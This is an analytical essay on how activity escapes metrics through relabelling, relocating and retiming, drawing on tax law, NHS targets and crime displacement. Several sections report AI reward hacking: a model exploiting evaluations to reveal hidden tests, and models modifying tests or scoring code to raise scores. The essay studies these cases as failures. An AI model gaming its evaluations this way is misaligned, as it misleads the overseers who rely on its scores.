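# Relabelling, relocating and retiming: three ways activity escapes a measured category

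## What a metric counts and what it leaves out

A metric is a rule that turns activity into a number, which someone then uses to judge or reward whoever is responsible for the activity. Examples include hospital waiting times, school exam results, a company's taxable profit, and the measures regulators set for banks' borrowing and firms' pollution. A metric counts an activity only if it carries a certain label, happens in a certain place or organisation, and falls within a certain period. Whoever is responsible for the number can therefore improve it by changing the label, place or timing while the activity itself continues as before.

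These moves are called relabelling, relocating and retiming. Each is an escape, which means it takes activity out of what the metric counts without changing the activity's substance. "Substance" means the feature that the metric's author cares about, whether or not the metric measures it. The same moves appear in machine learning, where developers train software by scoring its behaviour and the software sometimes raises its score without doing the work. Many of the recent cases come from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and repair programs. Developers often reward these agents for passing tests.

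### Scope, and a formula for it

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a measure as any mapping from states of the world to numbers, and a metric as a measure that someone uses to make decisions. A thermometer in a rented flat gives a measure. If the city fines landlords whenever the reading drops below 18 degrees, the reading becomes a metric, and the landlord has a reason to hang the thermometer in a warmer spot.

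Suppose a regulator allows a manufacturing firm to send at most 100 tonnes of "process waste" a year to landfill "from its own sites". The specification is the full statement of what the regulator counts: the rule, the definition of process waste, the list of sites, the reporting form and its guidance notes. For a piece of software, the specification would include the code that computes the score. The scope is the set of conditions in the specification that a load of waste must meet to count. It must be process waste, leave from one of the firm's own sites, and go to landfill within the calendar year. The measured category is all the waste that meets those conditions.

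A short formula captures this:

M = Σ v × L × P × T

M is the metric's value. The sum runs over all items of activity, here loads of waste, and v is the size of each item, here its weight in tonnes. L is 1 if the item's label is in scope and 0 if it is not. P does the same for the item's place or entity, and T for its time. Because the terms are multiplied, a single zero removes an item from the total, however large the item is.

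By December the firm has sent 100 tonnes to landfill and has another 20 in its yard. If it sends those as usual, it reports 120 tonnes and breaks the limit. It has three other choices.

| What the firm does with the last 20 tonnes | L | P | T | Tonnes reported | Tonnes that reach landfill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends them in the usual way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Declares them a by-product | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 120 |
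| Hands them to a contractor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 120 |
| Stores them until January | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 120 |

A firm that produces 120 tonnes of waste a year, but may send only 100 to landfill from its own sites, can report 100 tonnes in three ways. It can call the other 20 tonnes a by-product, which is a material that a factory makes incidentally and could in principle sell. Nobody buys it, so it goes to the same landfill. The firm can also have a contractor take the 20 tonnes to that landfill from the contractor's depot, which is not one of the firm's own sites. Or it can store the 20 tonnes until the new year. They then reach the landfill a few weeks late and use up 20 tonnes of next year's allowance, so a firm that goes on producing 120 tonnes a year will have 40 tonnes to deal with the following December. The figure of 100 is correct under the rule as written in all three cases, although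 in the first case this requires that the rule leave the firm free to decide what is a by-product.

The firm could reach the same figure in two other ways. If it redesigns its process and makes 20 tonnes less waste, v falls and landfill receives 100 tonnes. It could also write 100 on the form when the rule gives 120, but this changes none of the four terms, and the figure on the form is not M.

The landfill rule counts something the firm wants to keep low. Other metrics are shares, which the same move can raise by shrinking the denominator. A program that passes eight tests out of ten scores 80 per cent. Taking the two failed tests out of scope raises the score to 100 per cent without improving the program.

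People can easily underestimate how much a metric's scope conditions matter, because the specification usually stays fixed while they argue about the result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, varied one such condition when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is roughly the length of software task, in the working time of a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, for instance by building exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when those runs were marked as failures, which is METR's standard practice, 71 hours when they were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they were accepted as successes. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement, and the interval around the 71-hour estimate stretches from 13 hours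 to 11,400. But the model's behaviour was identical in all three calculations, so a party that could choose how to label the cheating runs could move the result by a factor of more than twenty.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known general statement about metrics under pressure comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply to guide policy. Each tended to choose the definition of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often most severely for the definition the central bank had chosen. That year, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account reposted on a central-banking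 blog, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deep analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The popular wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too strong. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and temperature remains a good measure. Similarly, the number of smallpox infections is a very good guide to whether a campaign against the disease is succeeding. He reads Goodhart's warning as being about proxies, quantities that stand in for the thing one cares about, and takes the lesson to be that one should target the thing itself.

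That is good advice, but it would not have helped the regulator in the landfill example, because the rule already targets the thing itself, tonnes of waste going into the ground. The rule fails because of the conditions around that quantity. A count of smallpox infections has the same weakness, since it stays accurate only as long as doctors record the disease under that name, in clinics that report, before the count closes. Davies accepts that targeting the right thing does not guarantee success, and that gaming a system is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described.

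Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures attributed to Goodhart's law into four kinds. The first comes from noise, because picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors. The second occurs when pressure pushes the system into extreme conditions where an old relationship no longer holds, and the third when the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. The fourth, which they call adversarial, involves a second party with its own goals. One adversarial case is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly legendary story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator offers an incentive tied to the metric, and the agent responds by changing some cause of the metric that the regulator had never observed or had assumed was constant.

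L, P and T are causes of that sort. Before the cap existed, the firm had no reason to call its waste a by-product or to route it through someone else's depot. All three switches stood at 1 for almost every tonne, so M and the true total agreed. A regulator who checked the metric against ten years of records would have found it very accurate, but could not have learned from them how accurate it would be once a firm could gain by flipping a switch.

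### Reward functions as metrics

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns to maximise a numerical reward within an environment by attempting a task repeatedly. The agent is the program that chooses actions. The environment is whatever it acts on, such as a video game, a simulated robot arm or a folder of source code. The reward function is the rule, normally written in code, that assigns a number to what happens. The paper gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

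Training is divided into episodes, each a single bounded run of the task, such as one game or one attempt at a programming problem. The agent's score is its total reward over the episode. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

A reward function therefore fits the definition of a metric, because it is a rule that turns activity into a number, and the number decides which behaviour the training strengthens. Total reward is also a sum over items, like M. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) builds its analysis on the fact that total reward is linear in how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there, so one can compute the total by multiplying each count by the reward for that event and adding up the results. The size v is the reward or penalty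 that an event carries. L is 1 if the event matches the description in the code, P is 1 if it happens in a part of the environment that the code reads, and T is 1 if it happens before the episode ends, or at the moment when the code checks.

Dharna and colleagues' robot can also illustrate this. Its designer wants a clean house with everything in its place, but writes a reward function that penalises only visible clutter. The robot can earn a high score by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. Each object is still in the wrong place, but P has gone from 1 to 0.

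Some tasks give a single reward at the end of the episode. For example, a developer may give a coding agent a reward of 1 if no test fails and 0 otherwise. Here the metric M is the number of failed tests, and the agent gets the reward when M = 0, much as the firm satisfies the regulator when M is 100 or less. M doesn't include tests that would have failed but never ran.

The firm's managers see an opening in the rule and decide to use it, but a trained agent can learn to exploit one without deciding to. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that early, simple algorithms found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training then reinforced it. More recent systems often reason explicitly about fooling the code that grades them. The formula covers both accidental and deliberate cases because it has no term for intention.

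### Specification gaming and reward hacking

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A student who copies a classmate's homework does this. In another example, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward function, so a bug in a physics simulator is part of the specification, just as a badly chosen formula is.

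Specification gaming is a wider category than escape. The Lego reward went wrong because it measured the wrong quantity, which is a fault in the formula's v, but nothing left the metric's scope. In an escape, the quantity may be well chosen, and the problem comes from L, P or T.

Reward hacking is specification gaming by an AI system trained on a reward or score. The term originally referred to behaviour in training, but evaluators now also use it for finished models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to systems that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted a task's set-up instead of solving the problem. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses "cheating" for cases where a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. The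 centre's fuller write-up, published by its parent agency, NIST, adds that a valid measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. Similarly, the substance of an activity is whatever the metric's designer was trying to capture, and in hard cases one has to ask the designer.

Formal definitions are stricter, and they differ. Skalse and colleagues compare a proxy reward, which the designer wrote down, with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. They call the proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. Few proxies meet this condition. If the agent may adopt any policy (a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness), the condition holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance on how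 to act. Making the reward narrower by leaving terms out doesn't usually help either. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than some base policy. In the paper's traffic example, the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time, and the base policy is typical human driving. An AI controller is hacking its reward if it leaves commuters worse off than human drivers would.

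The baseline test misses a pure escape. The firm sends 120 tonnes to landfill both before and after the manoeuvre, so the true outcome is no worse and, by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, nothing has been hacked. Krakovna and colleagues' definition covers the case, because the regulator wanted less waste in the ground and did not get it. This broader definition is more useful for escapes, since much of the harm they do is to misinform the regulator. A report of 120 tonnes would have led to a fine or an inspection, but the firm reports 100 and faces neither.

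## The three escapes defined and told apart

An escape turns one of the three switches, L, P or T, from 1 to 0 while the substance of the activity stays the same. To find out which switch changed, one can put a single fact back as it was, leave the others as they are now, and apply the rule again.

| Escape | Switch | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | L | Would the activity count if it still had its old description? |
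| Relocating | P | Would the activity count if it still happened in its old place or entity? |
| Retiming | T | Would the activity count if it still happened at its old time? |

If the answer to one question is yes, the activity escaped by that route. If all three answers are no, the activity may fail two or more conditions at once, and one has to restore them together. Lehman Brothers' Repo 105 deals, for example, depended on both label and timing, because the bank used them to book short-term borrowing as sales around its reporting dates.

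### What an escape is not

Hospitals provide good examples of escapes and of several things that resemble them. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the targets the British government set for the National Health Service in England in the early 2000s. The government published a yearly star rating for each trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or ambulance services). Managers of trusts that did badly risked public shaming and dismissal.

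One target required hospitals to give emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of admission. Some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. The trolleys moved, but this was relabelling, because moving a trolley would not have helped meet the target if it had still been called a trolley.

In a real reduction, v itself falls. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in April to June 2004, and at least some of that improvement was probably genuine. Lowe and Wilson (2017), in *Playing the Game of Outcomes-based Performance Management*, describe a statistical study in which Kelman and Friedman looked for signs of the predicted distortions in data from all English hospitals for 2003 to 2006 and found none. Lowe and Wilson also point out that such studies can test only for the forms of gaming their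 designers think of, and that staff interviewed in many countries describe gaming as routine.

False reporting leaves every switch at 1 and misstates v. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls) within eight minutes. If a service records its times honestly, the number of responses declines unevenly from minute to minute, with no unusual change at eight. Investigators found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times, and Bevan and Hood show a typical result, with a spike at eight minutes and few responses just after it. An auditor who applied the rule to the true times would get a different figure from the published one, which would not happen after an escape.

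Bevan and Hood group the use of ambiguous definitions with fabrication as two ways of concealing a missed target. This makes sense for a minister who wants to know whether to believe a result. The difference matters to someone who writes the rules, because an auditor can expose a fabricated time but may find nothing wrong with a trolley that the rules allow a hospital to call a bed.

Shifting effort towards measured tasks also differs from an escape, because no activity leaves the measured category. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number is probably higher. New patients did see a doctor sooner, and the follow-up appointments had never been in the measured category.

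Choosing easier cases changes who receives the service. There is anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once mortality figures were public. Deaths are rare, at about 2 per cent, so one more can badly damage a surgeon's figures for the year. If the patient goes without the operation, the substance has changed. If a colleague whose results are unpublished performs it instead, the first surgeon has relocated it. Ambulance trusts that allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns did not relocate activity in this sense, because rural calls were still counted. The callers just waited longer.

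Tampering alters the measuring device or the rule, while the label, place and time of the work stay the same. NIST cites METR's observation that some AI models raised their scores by "modifying the tests or scoring code". Applying the original rule to the same work would not give the new score.

### Precedents in tax, crime and public management

Economists worked out a similar division for income tax in the 1980s. Stiglitz (1986), in *The General Theory of Tax Avoidance*, a paper he first gave as a talk in 1985, identifies three basic principles behind most schemes:

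- **Postponement:** a tax that someone pays later costs less in today's money.
- **Arbitrage across individuals:** a family can move income from a member who pays a high marginal rate, the rate on the next dollar earned, to one who pays a low rate.
- **Arbitrage across income streams:** an investor can turn heavily taxed income into a type that the law taxes lightly, such as long-term capital gains, which are profits on assets held for a minimum period.

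These correspond closely to retiming, relocating between entities, and relabelling. Stiglitz also makes "unchanged substance" precise by designing his schemes to leave a person's consumption and bequests exactly as they would have been without the tax. In one scheme, an investor buys one security and sells short another (borrows it and sells it) whose price moves in exactly the same way. The short sale gains if the price falls, so any gain on one side cancels the loss on the other. On 31 December the investor closes the losing side and deducts the loss from that year's income, then closes the winning side on 1 January so that the gain falls into the next tax year. To keep avoiding tax, the investor has to repeat this on a larger scale the following December.

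Stiglitz observes that each principle depends on a different feature of the tax system. Postponement works because the authorities tax income when cash arrives. Moving income between individuals works because marginal rates rise with income, and converting one type of income into another works because legislators give favourable treatment to activities they want to encourage. This is a good reason to distinguish the three escapes, since a flat rate would remove the gain from moving income to a relative but not the gain from postponement.

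The match isn't perfect. Income often moves to a lower rate without leaving the tax altogether. In one of Stiglitz's examples, the law taxes long-term gains at 40 per cent of the full rate, so L would go from 1 to 0.4, and the formula has to allow values between 0 and 1. Stiglitz also treats one person facing different rates in different years as a case of arbitrage across individuals, but under the test questions it would be retiming.

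Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, gives evidence on how readily people use each response. The United States cut its top marginal income tax rate from 50 per cent in 1986 to 28 per cent in 1988, and the reported income of the highest earners rose sharply. Slemrod attributes most of the rise to timing and particularly to shifting, for example from the corporate to the individual tax base. He finds a "clear hierarchy" in which timing responds most, followed by income shifting and financial or "renaming" responses, while real activity such as work, saving and investment responds much less. He treats evasion separately, as the test questions do.

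Slemrod's "shifting" covers more than relocating. Moving profits to a subsidiary in a low-tax country changes the entity and the jurisdiction, but moving income from a company to its owner can also change the income's legal description. One of his examples may involve both retiming and false reporting. The timing of deaths appears to respond slightly to changes in estate tax, but Slemrod warns that some of this may be relatives changing the date they report.

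His hierarchy comes from American taxpayers, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, and the formula does not imply the same order elsewhere. But the easiest changes plausibly come first, since an investor can delay a sale by a day far more easily than reorganise a company. The most common escape need not cost the government the most. Stiglitz notes that the real interest rate on US government securities averaged less than 0.75 per cent from 1950 to 1984, so the government lost relatively little when taxpayers postponed a payment, even by many years.

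Research on crime uses similar categories to describe something different, the ways in which crime can move when the police or householders make it harder to commit. Thomas Reppetto classified these in 1976, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* lists the five forms as changes of place, time, target, method and type of crime. Gabor's *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981) reduced them to three dimensions, "spatial, temporal, or qualitative", which closely resemble place, time and label.

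Crime displacement differs from these escapes because a displaced crime is usually a new act against a new victim. Britain began to require steering locks on new cars around 1970. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, new cars fell from 20.9 per cent of all cars stolen in 1969 to 5.1 per cent in 1973, while the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves turned to older cars. A count of stolen new cars would have made the locks look more successful than they were. But no theft left the measured category, because some thefts of new cars stopped and thefts of older cars replaced them. The thieves also had no stake in the statistics, whereas whoever uses an escape normally does.

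Displacement is also less common than critics expect. Hesseling's *Displacement* reviews 55 studies and concludes that it is not inevitable and is limited when it does occur. EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) also finds it uncommon, but adds that displaced crime may end up outside the district of the police force responsible. These findings give little reason to expect escapes to be rare, because a burglar who meets a locked window has to find another suitable target, while a manager may only need to tick a different box. Hesseling's criticism of Reppetto, that several forms of displacement can occur together, is more relevant because escapes can also occur together.

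Radnor (2008), in *Muddled, massaging, manœuvring or manipulated?*, classifies gaming by public organisations in a two-by-two grid, according to its level (low or high) and its extent (internal or external). The four types differ in how serious their consequences are, so the grid can help a manager decide which cases to worry about. However, it does not identify the condition in the rule that allowed the activity to escape the category, and relabelling could fall into any of the four boxes. Radnor accepts that some cases may not fit a single box.

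### Whether the three escapes are exhaustive

The claim that there are only three escapes, alone or in combination, rests on these premises:

1. The metric adds up items, and each item's contribution depends only on its size, label, place and time.
2. The items stay the same, so nobody adds an item or divides the activity up differently.
3. The substance of each item stays the same, and v measures it correctly.
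4. The rule stays the same, and the reported figure is the one that the rule gives.
5. The figure falls.

If a sum of the same items falls, at least one item must be contributing less. That item's size has not changed, so its label, place or time must have gone out of scope. This conclusion depends on the premise that only label, place and time determine whether an item counts. Real rules also contain conditions such as a patient's age or whether a buyer is related to the seller. The formula can cover these only if "label" means every relevant feature other than place and time. The division is then exhaustive partly by definition, and relabelling covers a more mixed set of changes than the other two categories.

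Splitting tests the premise that items are fixed. Suppose an auditor counts what a council spends on contracts of more than £10,000 that it awards without competition. The council splits a £24,000 job into three £8,000 contracts with the same builder on the same day. The place, time and total size are unchanged, and each contract's description is true, but one item has become three. This can still be classed as relabelling, because describing the job as one contract would bring the whole £24,000 back into the count. Other splits are easier to classify. Stiglitz mentions a wealthy couple with four children who set up eight trusts and save up to $90,700 in tax for 1983. This is relocation, because their income moves to separate taxpayers with lower rates.

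Netting, which means counting only the difference between opposing items, breaks the same premise in another way, but it is not an escape. If a firm owns $100 million of a security and sells short $100 million of an identical one, a metric of its net position falls to zero. Both positions still have L, P and T equal to 1, but the firm has added an item with a negative v. A regulator who cares about losses from price changes should accept the zero, because the firm has removed that risk. If the regulator cares instead about the total size of the firm's commitments, it has chosen the wrong v.

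The division also covers changes to a denominator, provided that activity can enter the measured category as well as leave it. Suppose an ambulance trust reaches 70 of 100 Category A calls within eight minutes. If it reclassifies seven of the slow calls as less urgent, its score rises to 70 out of 93, or just over 75 per cent. If it instead adds 20 minor calls that it reached quickly, its score rises to 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent. L goes from 1 to 0 for the slow calls and from 0 to 1 for the minor ones. Bevan and Hood report that the share of emergency calls logged as Category A ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent across trusts. This range suggests that trusts had a lot of freedom in choosing the label, but it doesn't prove gaming, because the definition of a life-threatening emergency was unclear.

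### Patients held in ambulances

One response to the four-hour target for emergency departments is harder to classify. Cooke describes the target as a four-hour limit in the emergency department "from arrival to discharge or transfer to a ward". *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* reports that hospitals had to meet the target for 90 per cent of patients from March 2003 and 98 per cent from January 2005. Bevan and Hood report that some patients had to wait in queues of ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours.

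A patient waits 90 minutes in an ambulance and then three hours and 45 minutes inside the department. The hospital records only the time inside and meets the target, although the patient has waited five hours and 15 minutes. Applying the test questions to each minute of waiting shows that, under the wording that Cooke gives, the hospital has relocated the wait. The 90 minutes would have counted if the patient had spent them inside the department, but not if the patient had spent them in an ambulance at another time of day. The case looks like retiming because the hospital has delayed the start of the clock, but the clock starts late because of where the patient is.

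This would be retiming if the rule started the clock when a receptionist registered the patient. A hospital could then leave people unregistered in its own waiting room, and those minutes would count only if it registered them earlier. Something similar happened with a target for general practitioners to see patients within 48 hours. Bevan and Hood recount a voter's complaint to Tony Blair, the prime minister, that many practices would not book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Someone who wanted to see a doctor the following week presumably had to call again later, and the days before that call did not count. The patient was at home throughout, so this was retiming rather than relocating.

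The ambulance queues could also make the substance worse, because an ambulance waiting outside a hospital cannot answer another emergency. Bevan and Hood cite a fatal case. The word "unchanged" in the definition of an escape should therefore mean "no better".

Nobody seems to know how much of the reported improvement came from such queues. In 2004/05 official figures showed that hospitals dealt with 96 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported this. Uncounted time spent waiting outside might explain some of the gap, but the National Audit Office also found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded time. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* puts the ambulance time lost to handover problems at 606,000 hours in 2015–16, but says the target did not cause all of the delays.

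### Whether intent matters

A patient may wait in an ambulance because a manager wants to protect the hospital's figures, or because the department is full. The recorded wait is too short in both cases, so the manager's motive makes no difference to the metric's accuracy.

The intent of the metric's author matters because it determines what the substance is. For example, the US government exempted the interest on retirement accounts from tax to encourage saving. Someone who moves money into one takes income out of the tax base, but legislators wanted that, so the move isn't an escape even though a switch has changed. Stiglitz makes the related point that "tax avoidance" need not mean people are paying less than they should. But a law or target may have many authors who wanted different things, and then there may be no single answer to whether someone has defeated its purpose.

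NIST, which also judges AI evaluations by the evaluator's intent, gives two reasons for concern about unintended solutions. The result may not apply to work outside the test, and a comparison between models may penalise those that follow the purpose of the instructions. Both problems arise whether or not the model understood what the evaluator wanted. NIST considers a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions an important but separate issue.

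A provider's intent matters more for predicting what will happen next. Bevan and Hood distinguish four types of service provider. "Saints" volunteer their failures, while "honest triers" don't volunteer them but don't manipulate the data either. "Reactive gamers" share the government's broad goals but game the targets when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those goals and manipulate data to conceal what they do. Bevan and Hood argue that honest providers can learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and become reactive gamers. If a regulator starts counting time in ambulances, a hospital that kept patients there only because it was full will report longer waits, but one that did so to protect its figures may look for another gap in the rule.

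Intent also affects how a regulator should treat the people involved. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some adjustments came from junior staff who followed established but incorrect procedures, and others appeared to be deliberate manipulation. All the records needed correcting, but the junior staff needed better instructions and the apparent manipulation needed investigating.

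## Relabelling: changing what an activity is called

Relabelling sometimes requires only one word on a form. In other cases it requires a new legal structure, or a physical change that affects how the rule applies but otherwise matters to almost nobody, such as making an arrow slightly shorter.

### Features that invite relabelling

Relabelling is easiest when a rule identifies a category by its name, form or stated purpose. For many years the US tax authorities used four factors to separate corporations, whose profits are taxed twice (once in the company and again in the shareholders' hands), from partnerships, whose profits are taxed once. One factor was unlimited life, which a business lacked if the death, bankruptcy or withdrawal of a member would dissolve it. Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, explains that the members could agree to prevent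 the dissolution. The business could carry on indefinitely and still have a limited life for tax purposes.

Relabelling is also easier when the party being judged chooses the label. Company managers decide which costs to report as ordinary and which as one-off. McVay (2006), in *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting*, points out that a manager can describe normal severance pay as part of a restructuring. In the late 1990s a manager could also have included the salaries of permanent computer staff in the cost of preparing for the year 2000. An auditor can check that the company spent the money, but the paperwork may be too general to show what it was spent on.

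Relabelling is more attractive when something in a different category serves almost the same purpose. Companies can deduct interest on debt from their taxable profits, but not dividends on shares. In the 1990s, financial advisers developed a security called MIPS, which counted as debt for tax and as preferred stock (a type of share) for nearly every other purpose. Weisbach reports that it effectively replaced ordinary preferred stock.

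Finally, the difference in treatment has to be large enough to justify relabelling. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, note that the law is full of sharp lines, where a small change in someone's circumstances leads to a large change in their tax. Relabelling an item of size v is worthwhile if v × d is greater than c, where d is the difference in treatment per unit across the line and c is the cost of changing the label. Vague definitions, self-classification and close substitutes reduce c, while a sharper line increases d.

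### Weisbach's theory of where to draw lines

Any line in a tax system separates things that resemble each other. For example, selling a share triggers tax on the gain, while keeping it does not. Even if that difference is taken as fixed, some transactions fall between the two. An owner can keep the share and sell short an identical one, which brings in roughly the share's value in cash and removes the price risk but leaves the owner legally holding the share.

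Lawyers have often tried to settle such cases by asking what a "sale" or a "corporation" really is. Weisbach calls this approach "platonic" and argues that it fails because these words are clear at the extremes but unclear in the middle, where the disputes arise. Appeals to fairness do not help much either. If A and C deserve the same tax but are taxed differently, B will be taxed differently from one of them whichever side of the line it falls on.

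Weisbach proposes drawing the line where it causes the least deadweight loss, which is the harm a tax does to taxpayers beyond the money it raises. In his example, people buy 100 bushels each of wheat and barley at $1 a bushel, and the government puts a 30 per cent tax on wheat alone. If nobody changes what they buy, the tax raises $30. If people cut their wheat purchases to 50 bushels and buy barley instead, it raises $15, but they lose more than $15 because they like the new mixture of grain less.

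For a simple tax on one good, the deadweight loss is approximately

½ × ε × P × Q × t²

Here P is the price, Q is the quantity people would buy without the tax, and t is the tax rate. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which people cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. Because the rate is squared, doubling it quadruples the loss.

When placing B in a category, the law should usually treat it like its closest substitute, because people will otherwise switch between the two just to save tax. If butter is taxed, for instance, taxing margarine too reduces the number of people who give up butter. But the law should also avoid heavily taxing anything that people can easily abandon. These two aims can conflict, and Weisbach recommends being somewhat more willing to tax an ambiguous security as debt than as equity, since the rules for debt generally cause fewer distortions. *An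 Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (Weisbach, 2000) models the same choice for policymakers who can shift a boundary but cannot abolish the categories on either side.

In the 1990s, the US Treasury replaced the four-factor test with the check-the-box regulations. Roughly, a business now counts as a corporation if the public can trade its shares, and otherwise counts as a partnership unless it chooses not to. Public trading is harder to give up than a clause in a partnership agreement, because a business that needs to raise money from the public has no good substitute for it.

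Weisbach compares the two rules using ten imaginary businesses, each of which would owe $100 as a corporation. Under the public-trading rule, six of them would be corporations, but one rearranges its affairs to escape, so the government collects $500. Adding the four-factor test would make all ten corporations, but four rearrange their affairs to escape, so the government collects $600. The test would have raised another $500 if nobody had responded to it, but it actually raises $100. Weisbach divides $500 by $100 to get a cost of five, meaning taxpayers bear a burden of up to $5 for each extra dollar the government receives. If other taxes can raise money more cheaply, the government should use those instead.

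The figure of five is an upper limit, because it assumes that each business that escapes loses the full $100 it would have paid. If escaping takes only $10 of legal work, the four businesses that escape lose $40 between them and the extra taxpayer loses $100, so the burden is about $1.40 per dollar raised. Weisbach also notes signs that the new regulations cost the government more revenue than it expected. One reason is that companies began setting up businesses that were corporations under foreign law but partnerships under American law.

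The theory has to be adapted for metrics that do not raise money. Weisbach wants to minimise waste, and relabelling wastes nothing if it takes no money or effort. In his wheat example, if people regarded wheat and barley as perfect substitutes, a one-penny tax on wheat would make everyone switch to barley. Nobody would be worse off, and the government would collect nothing. But an official who used taxed wheat purchases to measure how much grain people ate would conclude that they had stopped eating it. The easiest escapes can therefore be the most damaging to a metric, even though an economist might worry about them least.

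Whoever writes a rule has some control over how easy it is to escape. Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002), in *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration*, argue that it is natural to treat responses such as working less as a result of people's preferences, which the government has to take as given. But the amount of avoidance also depends on policy. The government can reduce ε in the formula above by defining a category more carefully or spending more on enforcement.

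### Products redesigned to cross a line

Manufacturers can change their products, much as Weisbach's businesses change their legal form. In *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017) treat each good as a bundle of characteristics, such as a vehicle's carrying capacity and style. Tax laws also classify goods by their characteristics, because legislators cannot list every product anyone might invent. A line drawn at a certain level of one characteristic creates a "notch", where a tiny change in the product causes a jump in the tax.

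Manufacturers have redesigned products to fit into categories that are taxed less. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, a new type of motorcycle appeared with three wheels and long benches at the back, seating up to eight passengers. Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, which are vans without side windows, and manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back. When the United States taxed arrow shafts of 18 inches or more, manufacturers made them 17.9 inches long.

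Ford did something similar in the opposite direction with the Transit Connect, a small van. The United States charges a much higher import duty on cargo vans than on passenger vehicles. Ford imported the vans with rear seats so that they counted as passenger vehicles, then removed the seats from those it meant to sell as cargo vans. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that these were cargo vehicles, and Ford settled with the government in 2024. This is a clearer case of relabelling than the Indonesian motorcycle because the seats affected neither the van's shape nor its eventual use, whereas the motorcycle's passengers did travel in a different kind of vehicle.

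A numerical example shows how a notch changes what people buy. Suppose every vehicle costs £10,000 before tax. The tax is 5 per cent (£500) on vehicles that weigh up to 1,000 kg and 25 per cent (£2,500) on heavier ones. There are 600 buyers, whose ideal vehicle weights are spread evenly between 800 and 1,400 kg. A vehicle is worth £10 less to a buyer for each kilogram it weighs below their ideal.

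Someone who wants a 1,150 kg vehicle can settle for one of 1,000 kg, losing £1,500 in usefulness but saving £2,000 in tax. Someone who wants 1,300 kg would lose £3,000 by doing the same, so they pay the higher tax. The loss equals the tax saving at 1,200 kg. All 200 buyers whose ideal weight is between 1,000 and 1,200 kg therefore choose exactly 1,000 kg, and nobody buys a vehicle between those weights. Gillitzer and colleagues' model produces the same pattern, with a cluster of products on the low-tax side of the line and a gap on the other.

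The table compares this outcome with the outcomes under two other rules. Under the second rule, the higher tax rate is 15 per cent. Under the third, it is 25 per cent again, but carmakers can get the lower rate by changing a word in the registration papers, so buyers keep the vehicles they want.

| Tax rates | Cost of crossing the line | Buyers who cross | Tax collected | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
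| 5% and 25% | £10 per kg | 200 | £700,000 | £200,000 |
| 5% and 15% | £10 per kg | 100 | £600,000 | £50,000 |
| 5% and 25% | Nothing | 400 | £300,000 | £0 |
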